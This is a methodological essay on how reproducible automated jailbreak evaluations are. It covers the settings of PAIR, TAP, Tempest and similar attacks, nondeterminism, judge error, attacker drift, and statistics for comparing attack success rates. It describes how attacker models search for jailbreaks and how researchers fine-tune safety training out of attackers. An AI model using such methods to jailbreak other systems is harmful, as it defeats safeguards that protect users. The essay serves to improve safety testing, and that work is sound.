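*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls PAIR "a general red teaming template", meaning that testers can run it with different models. The name specifies the roles and the order of the steps, but not the models or the size of the search. TAP is just as flexible, and public testing tools implement it differently. garak, an open-source scanner for language models, keeps the original search settings but replaces both models. PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.tap* specifies a larger search, and Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack* specifies a much smaller one.

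| Version of TAP | Branching | Width | Depth | Attacker model | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 4 | 10 | 10 | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 |
| garak | 4 | 10 | 10 | Ministral 8B | GPT-5 nano |
| PandaGuard | 10 | 10 | 10 | tester's choice | tester's choice |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | 2 | 3 | 5 | tester's choice | tester's choice |

The threshold for success can differ too. Microsoft's sample code sets it at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Mehrotra and colleagues accept only 10 out of 10. "We ran TAP with default settings" could therefore refer to several quite different tests. To rerun PAIR or TAP, another team needs:

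- the exact version of the attacker model, and whether it ran from downloaded weights or through a hosted service
- the attacker model's full instructions, including any examples
- the temperature, other sampling settings and random seed for every model
- the target's version, standing instructions and response limit
- the judge's version, instructions and success threshold, and the text it receives
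- the size of the search and the rule for stopping it
- the software version, and what it does when the attacker model refuses or returns text in the wrong format
- a log of every prompt, response and score, including failed and deleted attempts

The details of the attacker model's instructions can greatly affect the ASR. When Chao and colleagues removed the examples from PAIR's instructions, the ASR on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. (Their main results give 88% for what appears to be the same setup as the 93%, and they do not explain the difference.) The judge's input also matters because an attacker model can dilute a request until a full answer to the prompt is no longer harmful. PAIR's judge receives the adversarial prompt with the response, whereas TAP's receives the seed request and so has a better chance of detecting the dilution.

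Refusals by the attacker model and formatting errors can make a target look stronger than it is. Microsoft recommends an unfiltered attacker model because one with ordinary safety training may decline to write the prompts. *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit*, by the security firm NCC Group, describes a test in which double quotation marks in a model's response broke the data format that later steps relied on. NCC Group recommends monitoring the attacker model's output closely and logging all generated requests.

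Even with all these details, a second run may not produce the same prompts. OpenAI's service did not offer deterministic sampling when Mehrotra and colleagues ran their tests. They suggest that their PAIR rates may differ from the published ones because of randomness in the attacker model and changes to the hosted models. With a complete log, another team can at least replay the original prompts or rescore the saved responses.

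## How much scores vary between identical runs

If a lab runs PAIR twice with the same target, settings and 100 seed requests, it might get an ASR of 37% on the first run and 44% on the second. The attacker model may have written better prompts in the second run, the target may have answered a borderline prompt that it refused in the first, or the judge may have scored similar responses differently.

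With a complete log, the lab can measure how much the attacker, target and judge each contribute to the variation. If it sends the saved responses to the judge again, any change in the score comes from the judge. If it sends the saved prompts to the target again, any change comes from the target and judge together. A new search also adds the attacker model's randomness, which a fixed template avoids. In PAIR and TAP, small variations can grow from one prompt to the next.

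### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same response

A target's responses can differ between identical runs even when its temperature is set to 0, which makes it always pick the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of these differences to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

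A server usually handles requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. To stay fast, its software adds numbers in a different order for a large batch than for a small one, which can slightly change how the results are rounded. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the response may then differ too. Thinking Machines found that this variation does not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order when a model generates text, although many engineers believe it does. An identical batch gives an identical result, but the tester can't control who else is using the server.

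To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different responses, the most common one 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Thinking Machines then ran the model with new software that adds numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 responses matched. The new software is slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. A lab can install such software on its own machines but not on a model that another company hosts.

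*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of graphics processors can also change responses at temperature 0. This happens especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can affect the many intermediate steps that follow.

Some differences come from the software used to run the model. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit for jailbreak research, compared Llama 3.1 8B's responses to prompts run singly and in batches of prompts of different lengths. The responses matched only 19% of the time with the standard code and 71% with corrected code. Some chat formats also insert the current date into every prompt, so the model receives slightly different text when a lab sends the same template in March and again in June. The toolkit therefore saves every token the model receives, including those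 the chat format adds.

Hosted models can differ widely in how repeatable their responses are. In May 2026, researchers studying the stability of jailbreak scores sent 20 harmless prompts, ten times each, to two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Differences in wording between runs affect the ASR only if the verdict changes too. To measure how often it does, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

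Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model at temperature 0 to the judge alone. Instability also varied by topic. Of 112 requests involving copyright, 89.3% had fewer than 16 of their 20 labels in agreement, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. The models reliably refused clearly dangerous requests but were inconsistent on those whose harm is debatable. A list of seed requests with many borderline cases will therefore give less repeatable scores than a list of obvious ones, even on the same target.

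### How large a difference to expect by chance

A short calculation turns this into a number. Let pᵢ be the probability that seed request i succeeds in a run, and let Xᵢ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The ASR is the average of the Xᵢ. Since Xᵢ is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and its variance is pᵢ − pᵢ², or pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the N requests succeed or fail independently of one another, their variances add up. Dividing the sum of the Xᵢ by N divides its variance by N², and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the ASR from run to run:

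SD = √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / N.

About two-thirds of runs land within one standard deviation of the long-run average. A request adds the most to the spread when pᵢ is 0.5, and nothing when its outcome is certain. Three lists of 100 requests can therefore have the same expected ASR of 50% and quite different spreads:

| Probability of success for each request | Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
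| 0.5 for all 100 | 25 | 5.0 points |
| 0.5 for 40, certain success for 30, certain failure for 30 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| Certain success for 50, certain failure for 50 | 0 | 0 |

Many papers use the textbook formula √(p̄(1 − p̄)/N), where p̄ is the average probability. It gives 5 points for all three lists because it estimates how much the ASR would vary if the lab also drew a new random sample of seed requests each time. That is the right error bar for a claim about harmful requests in general, provided the requests are a random sample. It is an upper limit on how much the ASR would vary between repeated tests on the same list.

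When a lab compares two runs, both vary, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times that of a single run. With 100 requests and an ASR of about 40%, the standard deviation is at most 4.9 points for one run and 6.9 for the difference between two, so the jump from 37% to 44% is not unusual. To halve the standard deviation, the lab needs four times as many requests of the same kind.

To estimate the pᵢ, a lab has to try each request many times, because the ASR alone doesn't reveal them. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Llama 2 chat models and 100 plain harmful requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The average one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the individual probabilities changed a lot. As the temperature rose, many requests that had practically never succeeded began to succeed occasionally,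 while many others became less likely to succeed.

To see why this matters for repeatability, compare two extremes with an ASR of 20%. If 20 requests always succeed and 80 always fail, the score never changes. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the standard deviation is 4 points. (The same shift has a much larger effect on best-of-K rates.)

### Shifts that affect a whole run

The formula assumes that the results of different requests are independent, but some kinds of variation affect every request in a run at once. The host may have updated the target between runs. A perturbation template may have drawn one table of misspellings and applied it to every prompt in the list. A lab may have changed the attacker model, or used an attack that reuses a strategy from early requests on all the later ones.

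Suppose such a shift raises or lowers every pᵢ by the same amount in a given run, and that its standard deviation between runs is σ. The variance of the ASR is then roughly

σ² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N².

Adding requests reduces only the second term. With σ at 4 points and every request's probability near 0.5, the standard deviation is 6.4 points for 100 requests, 4.7 for 400 and still 4.0 for 10,000. Averaging out the shift requires repeating the whole run under conditions that let it vary.

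Ordinary randomness in PAIR's attacker model does mostly average out over a longer list of requests. Each request starts with an empty history, so a lucky first prompt for one request doesn't help with the next, and each pᵢ already includes that luck.

Maple and colleagues propose a measure of how large a shared shift the choice of attack settings can cause. They take the best ASR among an attack's variants, subtract the mean, and divide by the best. A result of 0 means every variant performs equally well, and a result near 1 means the best variant scores far above the average. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the best variant reaches 81% and the average is about 16%, which gives 0.80. Two labs that each pick one variant could therefore get very different ASRs, however many requests they test.

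A lab can check for shared shifts by comparing the observed spread with the formula's prediction. Suppose five complete runs of 100 requests each give scores of 31%, 44%, 36%, 49% and 40%. Their standard deviation is 7.0 points, while the formula predicts at most 4.9 for independent requests with an average of 40%. The excess suggests a shared shift of around 5 points. But with only five runs, independent requests would produce a spread at least this large up to 9% of the time.

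Drawing many responses within one run does not show how much scores vary between runs. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests 100 times, which they describe as one experiment, not 100 repetitions. Because they did not repeat any complete run, they do not claim that the differences between their scores are statistically significant. The same caution applies to score differences in most jailbreak papers.

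### Asking the judge ten times

The researchers who tested Anthropic's models in May 2026 also measured how much each source of randomness can change a jailbreak score. They ran four attacks: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Best-of-N. Crescendo escalates a conversation over several turns. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes, until the judge flags a response. The targets were Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and one small open model each from Google and IBM. The researchers used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges and ran each attack with five random seeds.

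In most tests, an attack counts as successful after one harmful verdict. These researchers also had the judge score each result ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were harmful. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points (PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%) but did not change the attacks' ranking.

| What the researchers varied | Reported effect on ASR |
|---|---|
| Judge's temperature during final scoring | up to 54 points |
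| Harmful verdicts required during final scoring | 12 to 24 points |
| Harmful verdicts required during the search | 12 to 30 points |
| Judge's temperature during the search | 20 to 30 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge, no effect on the other attacks |
| Random seed of the attack | up to 20 points |
| Target's temperature during final scoring | up to 18 points |
| Target's temperature during the search | up to 18 points for the 70-billion-parameter model, otherwise none |

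The researchers conclude that relying on a single verdict inflates the ASR. That is probably true to some extent, since a search that stops at the first harmful verdict will tend to stop at responses judged harmful by chance. When they made the search continue until a result drew several harmful verdicts in a row, the attacks regained much of the lost ASR. But the drop of 12 to 24 points is a poor estimate of the inflation, because the ten-verdict rule removes real successes along with false alarms. A judge that recognises a truly harmful response 95% of the time, independently each time, gives ten harmful verdicts in a row only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Requiring a majority of the ten verdicts would balance the two kinds of error better.

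The paper's introduction and results contradict each other on whether a higher judge temperature raises or lowers the ASR. A lower ASR makes more sense under the ten-verdict rule. At temperature 0, the judge gives the same verdict all ten times. At temperature 1, the verdicts can vary, and a single harmless one turns a success into a failure. If one harmful verdict out of ten were enough for a success, a more random judge would raise the ASR instead.

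The evaluation set also seems to have been small. An appendix describes 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each, but the main percentages are all even numbers, which fits about 50 results per score much better than 5,000. With 50 results, the formula above gives a standard deviation of up to 7 points, and the highest and lowest of five runs would typically differ by as much as 16 points by chance. The 20-point effect of the random seed is therefore hardly larger than the difference expected by chance.

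PAIR and TAP varied less from seed to seed than single-pass sampling did, even though their prompts change on every run, probably because they make many attempts at each request. A request that succeeds 10% of the time in one attempt contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the variance, but after 90 independent attempts it is almost certain to have succeeded and contributes practically nothing. For a harder request with a 1% chance per attempt, the contribution rises from about 0.01 after one attempt to 0.24 after 90, because its overall chance of success is then about 60%. Making many attempts therefore makes scores more repeatable when nearly every request succeeds, as with PAIR here, but may make them less repeatable on a target that resists most attempts.

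All five targets were open models with fairly light safety training. The researchers left out commercial systems, whose extra filters could add randomness.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

A judge at temperature 0 may give the same verdict every time and be wrong every time. Chouldechova and colleagues show what such errors do to a score. As before, α is the true probability that an attack succeeds. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For a one-shot test, the expected score is

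E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On system A, the judge correctly flags 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46%. On system B, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the expected ASR is 60%. The two systems are equally unsafe, but a buyer who looked only at the scores would see a 14-point gap, and a larger test would make the buyer more confident that the gap was real.

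Such gaps occur with real models. A study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite found that both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely as harmful, but seldom made this error with other models.

If a lab knows both error rates for a target, it can solve the equation for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for system B, both of which equal 50%. But dividing by 0.60 also widens a run-to-run spread of 5 points to 8.3. The correction also requires error rates for each target, and usually for each attack, so people have to label a sample of responses from every combination of target and attack.

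The attack matters because different prompts draw different kinds of response. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with a list of refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with a Qwen model that followed written criteria for how specific and convincing a response was. DeepInception, one of the eight, is a fixed science-fiction template. On Llama 2 it compares with PAIR as follows:

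| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (fixed template, one response) | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| PAIR (attacker model, up to nine responses) | 88% | 60% | 8% |

PAIR looks far stronger than the template when responses are scored by refusal phrases or the classifier, but much weaker when they are scored by the Qwen judge, even though PAIR was allowed more attempts and the same Qwen model guided its search. The classifier may miss harm inside a story, and PAIR may have drawn many responses that neither refuse nor give real help. There are no human labels to settle the question. A lab that used only one of these judges would not have learned that its ranking depended on the choice of judge.

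Attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data show more clearly how a judge can be wrong. Across three targets, their success rate was 96.0% when measured by the absence of refusal phrases and 2.7% when measured by the Qwen judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase check counted these as successes because they contained no refusal phrases, although they didn't help with the request.

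### How accurate are the judges?

*HarmBench* and Llama Guard both came with evidence that their judges agree closely with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that this agreement breaks down on the strange responses that attacks produce. It compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels, covering five kinds of attack on four open models. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges often did little better. The *HarmBench* judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests, and 58% of those from the larger of two Gemma models.

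These figures are worse than a typical test would produce. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of a normal run and are easy to judge. A long search collects similarly difficult cases, because it discards refusals and stops at the first response the judge marks as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the flagged responses were harmful and 5,205 were not, although the percentages printed beside them are swapped. If the counts are right, more than three-quarters of the flags were false alarms.

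To correct for this, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. The method removes false alarms but does not add back the successes that the judge missed, so the corrected figure is better read as a lower limit. In the example with two equally unsafe systems, the method would give 38% and 45%, although the true rate for both is 50%.

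Adding more judges helps less than one might hope, because a majority vote doesn't correct errors that most of the judges share. On several types of request, the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed with each other almost unanimously but disagreed with the human raters.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied the same problem in the garak scanner. About 82% of garak's built-in judges are rules, such as lists of words to look for. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories on Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini at temperature 0. They repeated each scan three times, with up to 100 prompts per category, and collected about 23,000 responses. They scored every response with both garak's own judge and Grok 4.1, a general language model, and counted how often the two disagreed.

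In 22 of the 25 categories, the judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, including 97% in the category that tests whether a model goes along with false claims. The judges scored identical responses, so the whole difference comes from the choice of judge.

To determine which judge was right in the 22 unstable categories, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each response step by step, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and treated its answers as the reference. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89%. These accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with another language model. To test the reference, one of the researchers labelled 200 responses. GPT-5.2 matched 93% of the labels, and 10 of its 14 errors were false alarms. One person's labels are weak evidence, but the gap between 72% and 89% is wide enough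 that a few points of error in the reference probably wouldn't reverse the ranking.

The team also put ranges of up to ±33 points around the ASRs. The width is the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagree, so it shows how far the score would move if every disagreement went the same way. The ranges are therefore not confidence intervals in the usual sense. The real bias is likely to be smaller because some of the errors cancel out.

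Garak's own rules were more accurate than Grok in four of the 22 categories, including TAP. On responses to TAP's prompts, the rules agreed with the reference 82.1% of the time and Grok 74.6%. Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model that did worse than Grok overall, agreed with it 94.0% of the time. Replacing all of garak's judges with Grok would have made the scan more accurate as a whole but the TAP score less accurate.

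## What happens to scores when the attacker model changes

Changing the model that writes the prompts could change the attack success rate (ASR) a lab measures, even with a perfect judge. Attacker drift is a change in scores caused by the attacker model rather than the target. Like other shifts that affect a whole run, it does not average out over more seed requests.

Chao and colleagues used PAIR to attack Vicuna-13B with three attacker models. The ASR was 88% with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna attacking itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did worst because it had safety training that the other two lacked, and because open models follow PAIR's required output format more easily. Both reasons concern the attacker rather than the target. The TAP paper doesn't compare attackers, because Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna as the attacker in every test.

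The gap between attacker models can be much wider. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four attacker models the same instructions. Each attacker tried 70 harmful requests on nine target models in ten-turn conversations, and three judges rated the responses for harm from 0 to 5.

| Attacker model | Requests that drew the top harm score | 95% confidence interval |
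|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 81–95% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 77–93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 60–81% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 7–23% |

These percentages correspond to 63, 61, 50 and 9 of the 70 requests, so a request appears to count as a success if any of the nine targets gave a top-scoring response. Qwen3 235B failed largely because it revealed its plans to the targets. It also confused its role at times and steered the conversation towards safe topics. A lab that replaced DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen3 235B between two releases could report a fall of 77 percentage points even if the targets had not changed.

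### How attackers change and what to record

Some changes are the lab's own choice, and others come from the company that hosts the attacker model.

| Change | How it appears to the lab | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update by the provider | Same model name, different prompts | Date and version identifier of every call; results of a regular check on a fixed target |
| Retirement of a version | Calls fail or go to a replacement | Model name requested and model name returned; announced retirement date |
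| Deliberate upgrade | New model name, often with new instructions | Both versions, a hash of the instructions, results of an overlap run |
| New safety training or filters | Fewer real attacks reach the target | Every raw output, including retries; refusals and format errors for each seed request |

Silent updates to the attacker model are the hardest to detect because the version identifier may stay the same. To check for them, a lab can keep an open model on its own machines as a fixed target and attack it at every test, using the same judge. If the ASR on this target changes by more than it normally varies between runs, the attacker has probably changed. With only 100 requests, this check will miss small changes.

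A cheaper check is to save some of the attacker's inputs, including the histories of failed attempts, and rerun them every month. A jump in the attacker's refusal rate, the length of its prompts or the share of prompts that stray from the request shows that the attacker's writing has changed, but not how much the ASR will change.

### When the attacker refuses

An attacker with ordinary safety training may refuse most of its assignments. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how refusals weaken over long conversations, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The researchers trained their own attacker from Llama 3.1 70B instead, and even that model sometimes refused. (They use "attacker drift" in a different sense, for an attacker that loses its focus during a conversation.)

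How often an attacker refuses depends heavily on the model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained each model to play both attacker and defender. As an attacker, Llama 3.1 8B refused 25.27% of the time. A version altered beforehand to suppress refusals still refused 7.21% of the time, while the Qwen models did not refuse.

Counting only the attacker model's plain refusals will miss some of its failures. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an attack that plans over long conversations, Llama 3.3 70B failed as the attacker in two ways. Sometimes it refused in plain text, which the software could not read, so the attack stopped. At other times it produced correctly formatted output that contained no real attack, and the attacker and target then had a long, harmless conversation. A format check catches the plain refusals,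 but a person or a model has to read the prompts to find the empty attacks.

Better instructions reduced the number of empty attacks, but they were still too common for a full test, so the researchers used only Qwen3 models as attackers. Qwen3 235B, from the same family, was the weakest attacker in Hagendorff and colleagues' test, so a model's usefulness as an attacker probably depends a good deal on the instructions and software used with it.

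If the attacker refuses a share r of its attempts and a real attack succeeds with probability q, the expected one-shot ASR is (1 − r)q. With q fixed at 40%, a rise in r from 5% to 25% lowers the ASR from 38% to 30%, so the target looks eight percentage points safer although it is the same model.

With K independent attempts on each request, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − (1 − r)q)ᴷ.

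Occasional refusals by the attacker model barely change the attack success rate (ASR) when the attempt budget is large. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attacker makes 90 attempts per request, independent refusals at a rate of 25% lower the chance of at least one success from 99.0% to 96.8%. But refusals are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker with safety training will probably refuse some subjects nearly every time. If it refuses every attempt on 25 of 100 requests, the ASR cannot exceed 75% with any budget. An overall refusal rate of 25% is consistent with both cases, so refusals have to be logged for each request.

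Dropping the refused requests from the score can still bias it. Suppose the attacker never writes a real attack for 25 of 100 requests, and 30 of the other 75 succeed. The ASR is 30% if the lab counts the refusals as failures and 40% if it leaves them out. The 40% is a fair estimate for all 100 requests only if the 25 were no easier or harder than the rest, which is doubtful, since they may be the most plainly harmful ones. A willing attacker with the same success on the other 75 would have scored between 30% and 55%, depending on how many of the 25 succeeded. The lab can publish the 30% and 40% figures with the refusal rate.

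### The attacker's ability relative to the target's

An attacker that never refuses may still be too weak for the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 requests from *HarmBench*. To keep refusals from distorting the results, they first "unlocked" 22 open models, removing most of their safety training by briefly training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. Each attack had up to 25 attempts per request, and a separate judge scored all the responses afterwards.

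An attacker's average attack success rate (ASR) rose almost in a straight line with its general ability, measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. For a given target, the ASR followed an S-shaped curve and dropped steeply once the target's ability passed the attacker's.

To describe the curve, Panfilov and colleagues define a capability gap. If a is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and t is the target's, both between 0 and 1, the gap is

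δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

It is zero when the two scores are equal and negative when the target is more able. Their median curve across targets is

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62. Putting that value into the formula shows what happens to a lab that keeps one attacker while its targets improve:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted ASR |
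|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.70 | −0.36 | 20% |
| 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |

The fall from 51% to 9% shows that the newer targets resist this attacker better, but not that they resist the attackers available by then. If the lab instead replaced its attacker for each release, so that the attacker's ability always matched the target's, the gap would stay at zero and the predicted ASR would be 31% every time. That constant score would hide the targets' improvement against older attackers.

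The formula is a rough guide because it uses general ability as a stand-in for resistance, and companies differ in how much safety training they give models of similar ability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their MMLU-Pro scores would predict. Llama 2 often refused even harmless requests, and Panfilov and colleagues think Llama 3 8B was trained against attacks like theirs.

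Each attacker in this study also served as the judge that guided its own search, so changing the attacker also changed the judge. Panfilov and colleagues tested the judge's effect by running PAIR with two fixed attackers and several guiding judges. The best-of-25 rate hardly changed. Better guiding judges raised the ASR only when the lab could use just the judge's top-ranked prompt. A lab can therefore largely separate the attacker's effect from the judge's in PAIR by saving every response and scoring them all later with one fixed judge. This may work less well for TAP, whose evaluator also decides which branches continue.

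Changing the attacker model can also change how attack methods rank. Crescendo scored below PAIR and TAP overall when all three had the same number of attempts. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's stronger original results to its attacker, GPT-4.

They acknowledge that their measure of ability would not capture special training in how to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI described an attacker with such training, GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). It learned by attacking a varied set of defenders that were learning at the same time. It mainly writes prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. With the same number of trial attacks on the defender, GPT-Red had a higher ASR than GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model. GPT-Red also found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

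OpenAI has also used successively stronger attackers. Wallace and colleagues trained several precursors to GPT-Red over six months and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.2. They use GPT-Red to train and evaluate new models. If each release faces a stronger attacker than the last, its raw ASR will understate the improvement. But a target trained against an attacker may have adapted to that attacker's patterns, which makes the improvement look larger than it would against an unfamiliar one. A single ASR cannot separate these opposing effects. Tests with an attacker not used in training would help.

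### The TEMPEST replication

Tempest is an attack in which an attacker model explores several branches of a conversation with the target and drops the weak ones. *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) reported success rates of 92% to 100% on three targets. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) ran the attack on ten other models.

| | Zhou and Arel | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Mixtral | DeepSeek V3.1 |
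| Branches | up to 5 | up to 6 |
| Turns per conversation | up to 5 | up to 5 |
| Main judge | GPT-4 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Targets | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B | ten others |
| Seed requests | 100 from *JailbreakBench* | the same 100 |
| ASR | 92–100% | 42–100% |

Young replicated Zhou and Arel's work with a different attacker but wrongly names GPT-4 as the original attacker. In Zhou and Arel's paper, GPT-4 was the judge and one of the targets. Young also gives the original ASR for Llama 3.1 70B as 97%, but the paper reports 92%.

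Six of the ten models had an ASR between 96% and 100%, and Young concludes that the attack still works on newer models. That is a fair conclusion about the whole setup, but the similarity to the original scores does not show that changing the attacker had no effect, because the branches, judge and targets changed too. If DeepSeek V3.1 is a stronger attacker than Mixtral and the new targets are harder to attack than GPT-4, the two effects could cancel out and leave the score near 97%. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for a stronger attacker to raise them.

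The judge probably had some effect on the scores. Young compared DeepSeek V3.1's verdicts on 500 conversations with Llama Guard 3's, and they differed on 106. Only DeepSeek V3.1 labeled 74 of these harmful, and only Llama Guard 3 labeled the other 32 harmful, so the share labeled harmful was 8.4 percentage points higher with DeepSeek V3.1. Young calls DeepSeek V3.1's tendency "conservative", but labeling more conversations harmful raises the ASR.

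The number of branches can matter even more. In Zhou and Arel's tests on GPT-4, ASR rose from 41% with one branch to 97% with five. A sixth could add at most three points there, but it might add more on a target that resists the first five.

Comparisons within Young's results are more reliable. Kimi K2 had an ASR of 97%, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it responds, had 42%. The attacker, branches, judge and requests were the same for both, so the 55-point gap is good evidence that these two targets differ under this attack.

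To measure the new attacker's effect, another team could first rerun the original setup with Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public, and then change only the attacker, from Mixtral to DeepSeek V3.1.

### Working out an overlap run

An overlap run tests the same target with the old and the new attacker. Suppose a lab upgrades its attacker at the same time as a new target comes out. It keeps the seed requests, judge and attempt budget the same and runs all four combinations:

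| | Old target | New target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| New attacker | 55% | 30% | −25 points |
| Change | +15 points | +10 points | |

Without the overlap runs, the lab would have only the 40% and 30% figures and would report a 10-point improvement. The table shows that the target improved by 20 points under the old attacker and 25 under the new one. Because the new attacker is stronger, the 10-point figure would miss at least half of the improvement.

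The 10-point fall splits into a target effect and an attacker effect in two ways, depending on which change the lab counts first:

- target first, then attacker: −20 + 10 = −10
- attacker first, then target: +15 − 25 = −10

Both figures are correct, because the size of the target's improvement depends on the attacker model. The lab should report both rather than their average of 22.5 points, which would not describe the improvement against either attacker.

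Which attacker shows the larger improvement also depends on the scale. In relative terms, the new target looks slightly better under the old attacker, whose successes fell by 50%, compared with 45% for the new one. On the scale that Panfilov and colleagues use, the two results nearly agree. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) fell to 0.38 of their former value under the old attacker and to 0.35 under the new one. We may therefore learn little about either attacker from the 5-point difference between the two improvements.

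The 5-point difference between the two improvements could also be chance. With 100 requests in each run, the textbook formula gives a standard deviation of up to 6.3 points for the 20-point improvement, 6.8 for the 25-point improvement and 9.3 for the difference between them. Both improvements are more than three standard deviations from zero, but the difference between them is well within the range expected from chance.

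A lab that cannot do all four runs can compare the targets with one overlap run. It can run the old attacker on the new target, which gives the 20-point figure, or the new attacker on the old target, which gives the 25-point figure. Both models in the overlap run must still be available. If the provider retires the old attacker and the old target before the lab has run either combination, the lab cannot use the 40% and 30% scores to compare the targets, so it has to schedule the overlap run before the retirement date.

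### Choosing an attacker for repeated tests

Tests are easiest to repeat when the attacker is an open model with stored weights, because no provider can update or withdraw it. A lab can also unlock the model to prevent most refusals. However, Panfilov and colleagues found that unlocked attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target, and the researchers had to train them a second time to correct this. Unlocking changed MMLU-Pro scores by no more than four points but lowered scores on an instruction-following test by as much as 18. The lab should therefore treat an unlocked model as a new attacker, store its weights and give it its own version name.

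The greater drawback of a pinned attacker is that it becomes weaker relative to each new target. Once its attack success rate is close to zero, its scores can no longer show which of two targets is more robust, and a reader may mistake a low score for evidence of safety against current attackers.

A dated version of a hosted model can be a stronger attacker, and other labs can at least request it by name until the provider retires it. The provider may also put new filters around the model without changing it, so the lab still needs to track refusals and run its check on a fixed target. The lab also cannot unlock a hosted model if it does not have the weights.

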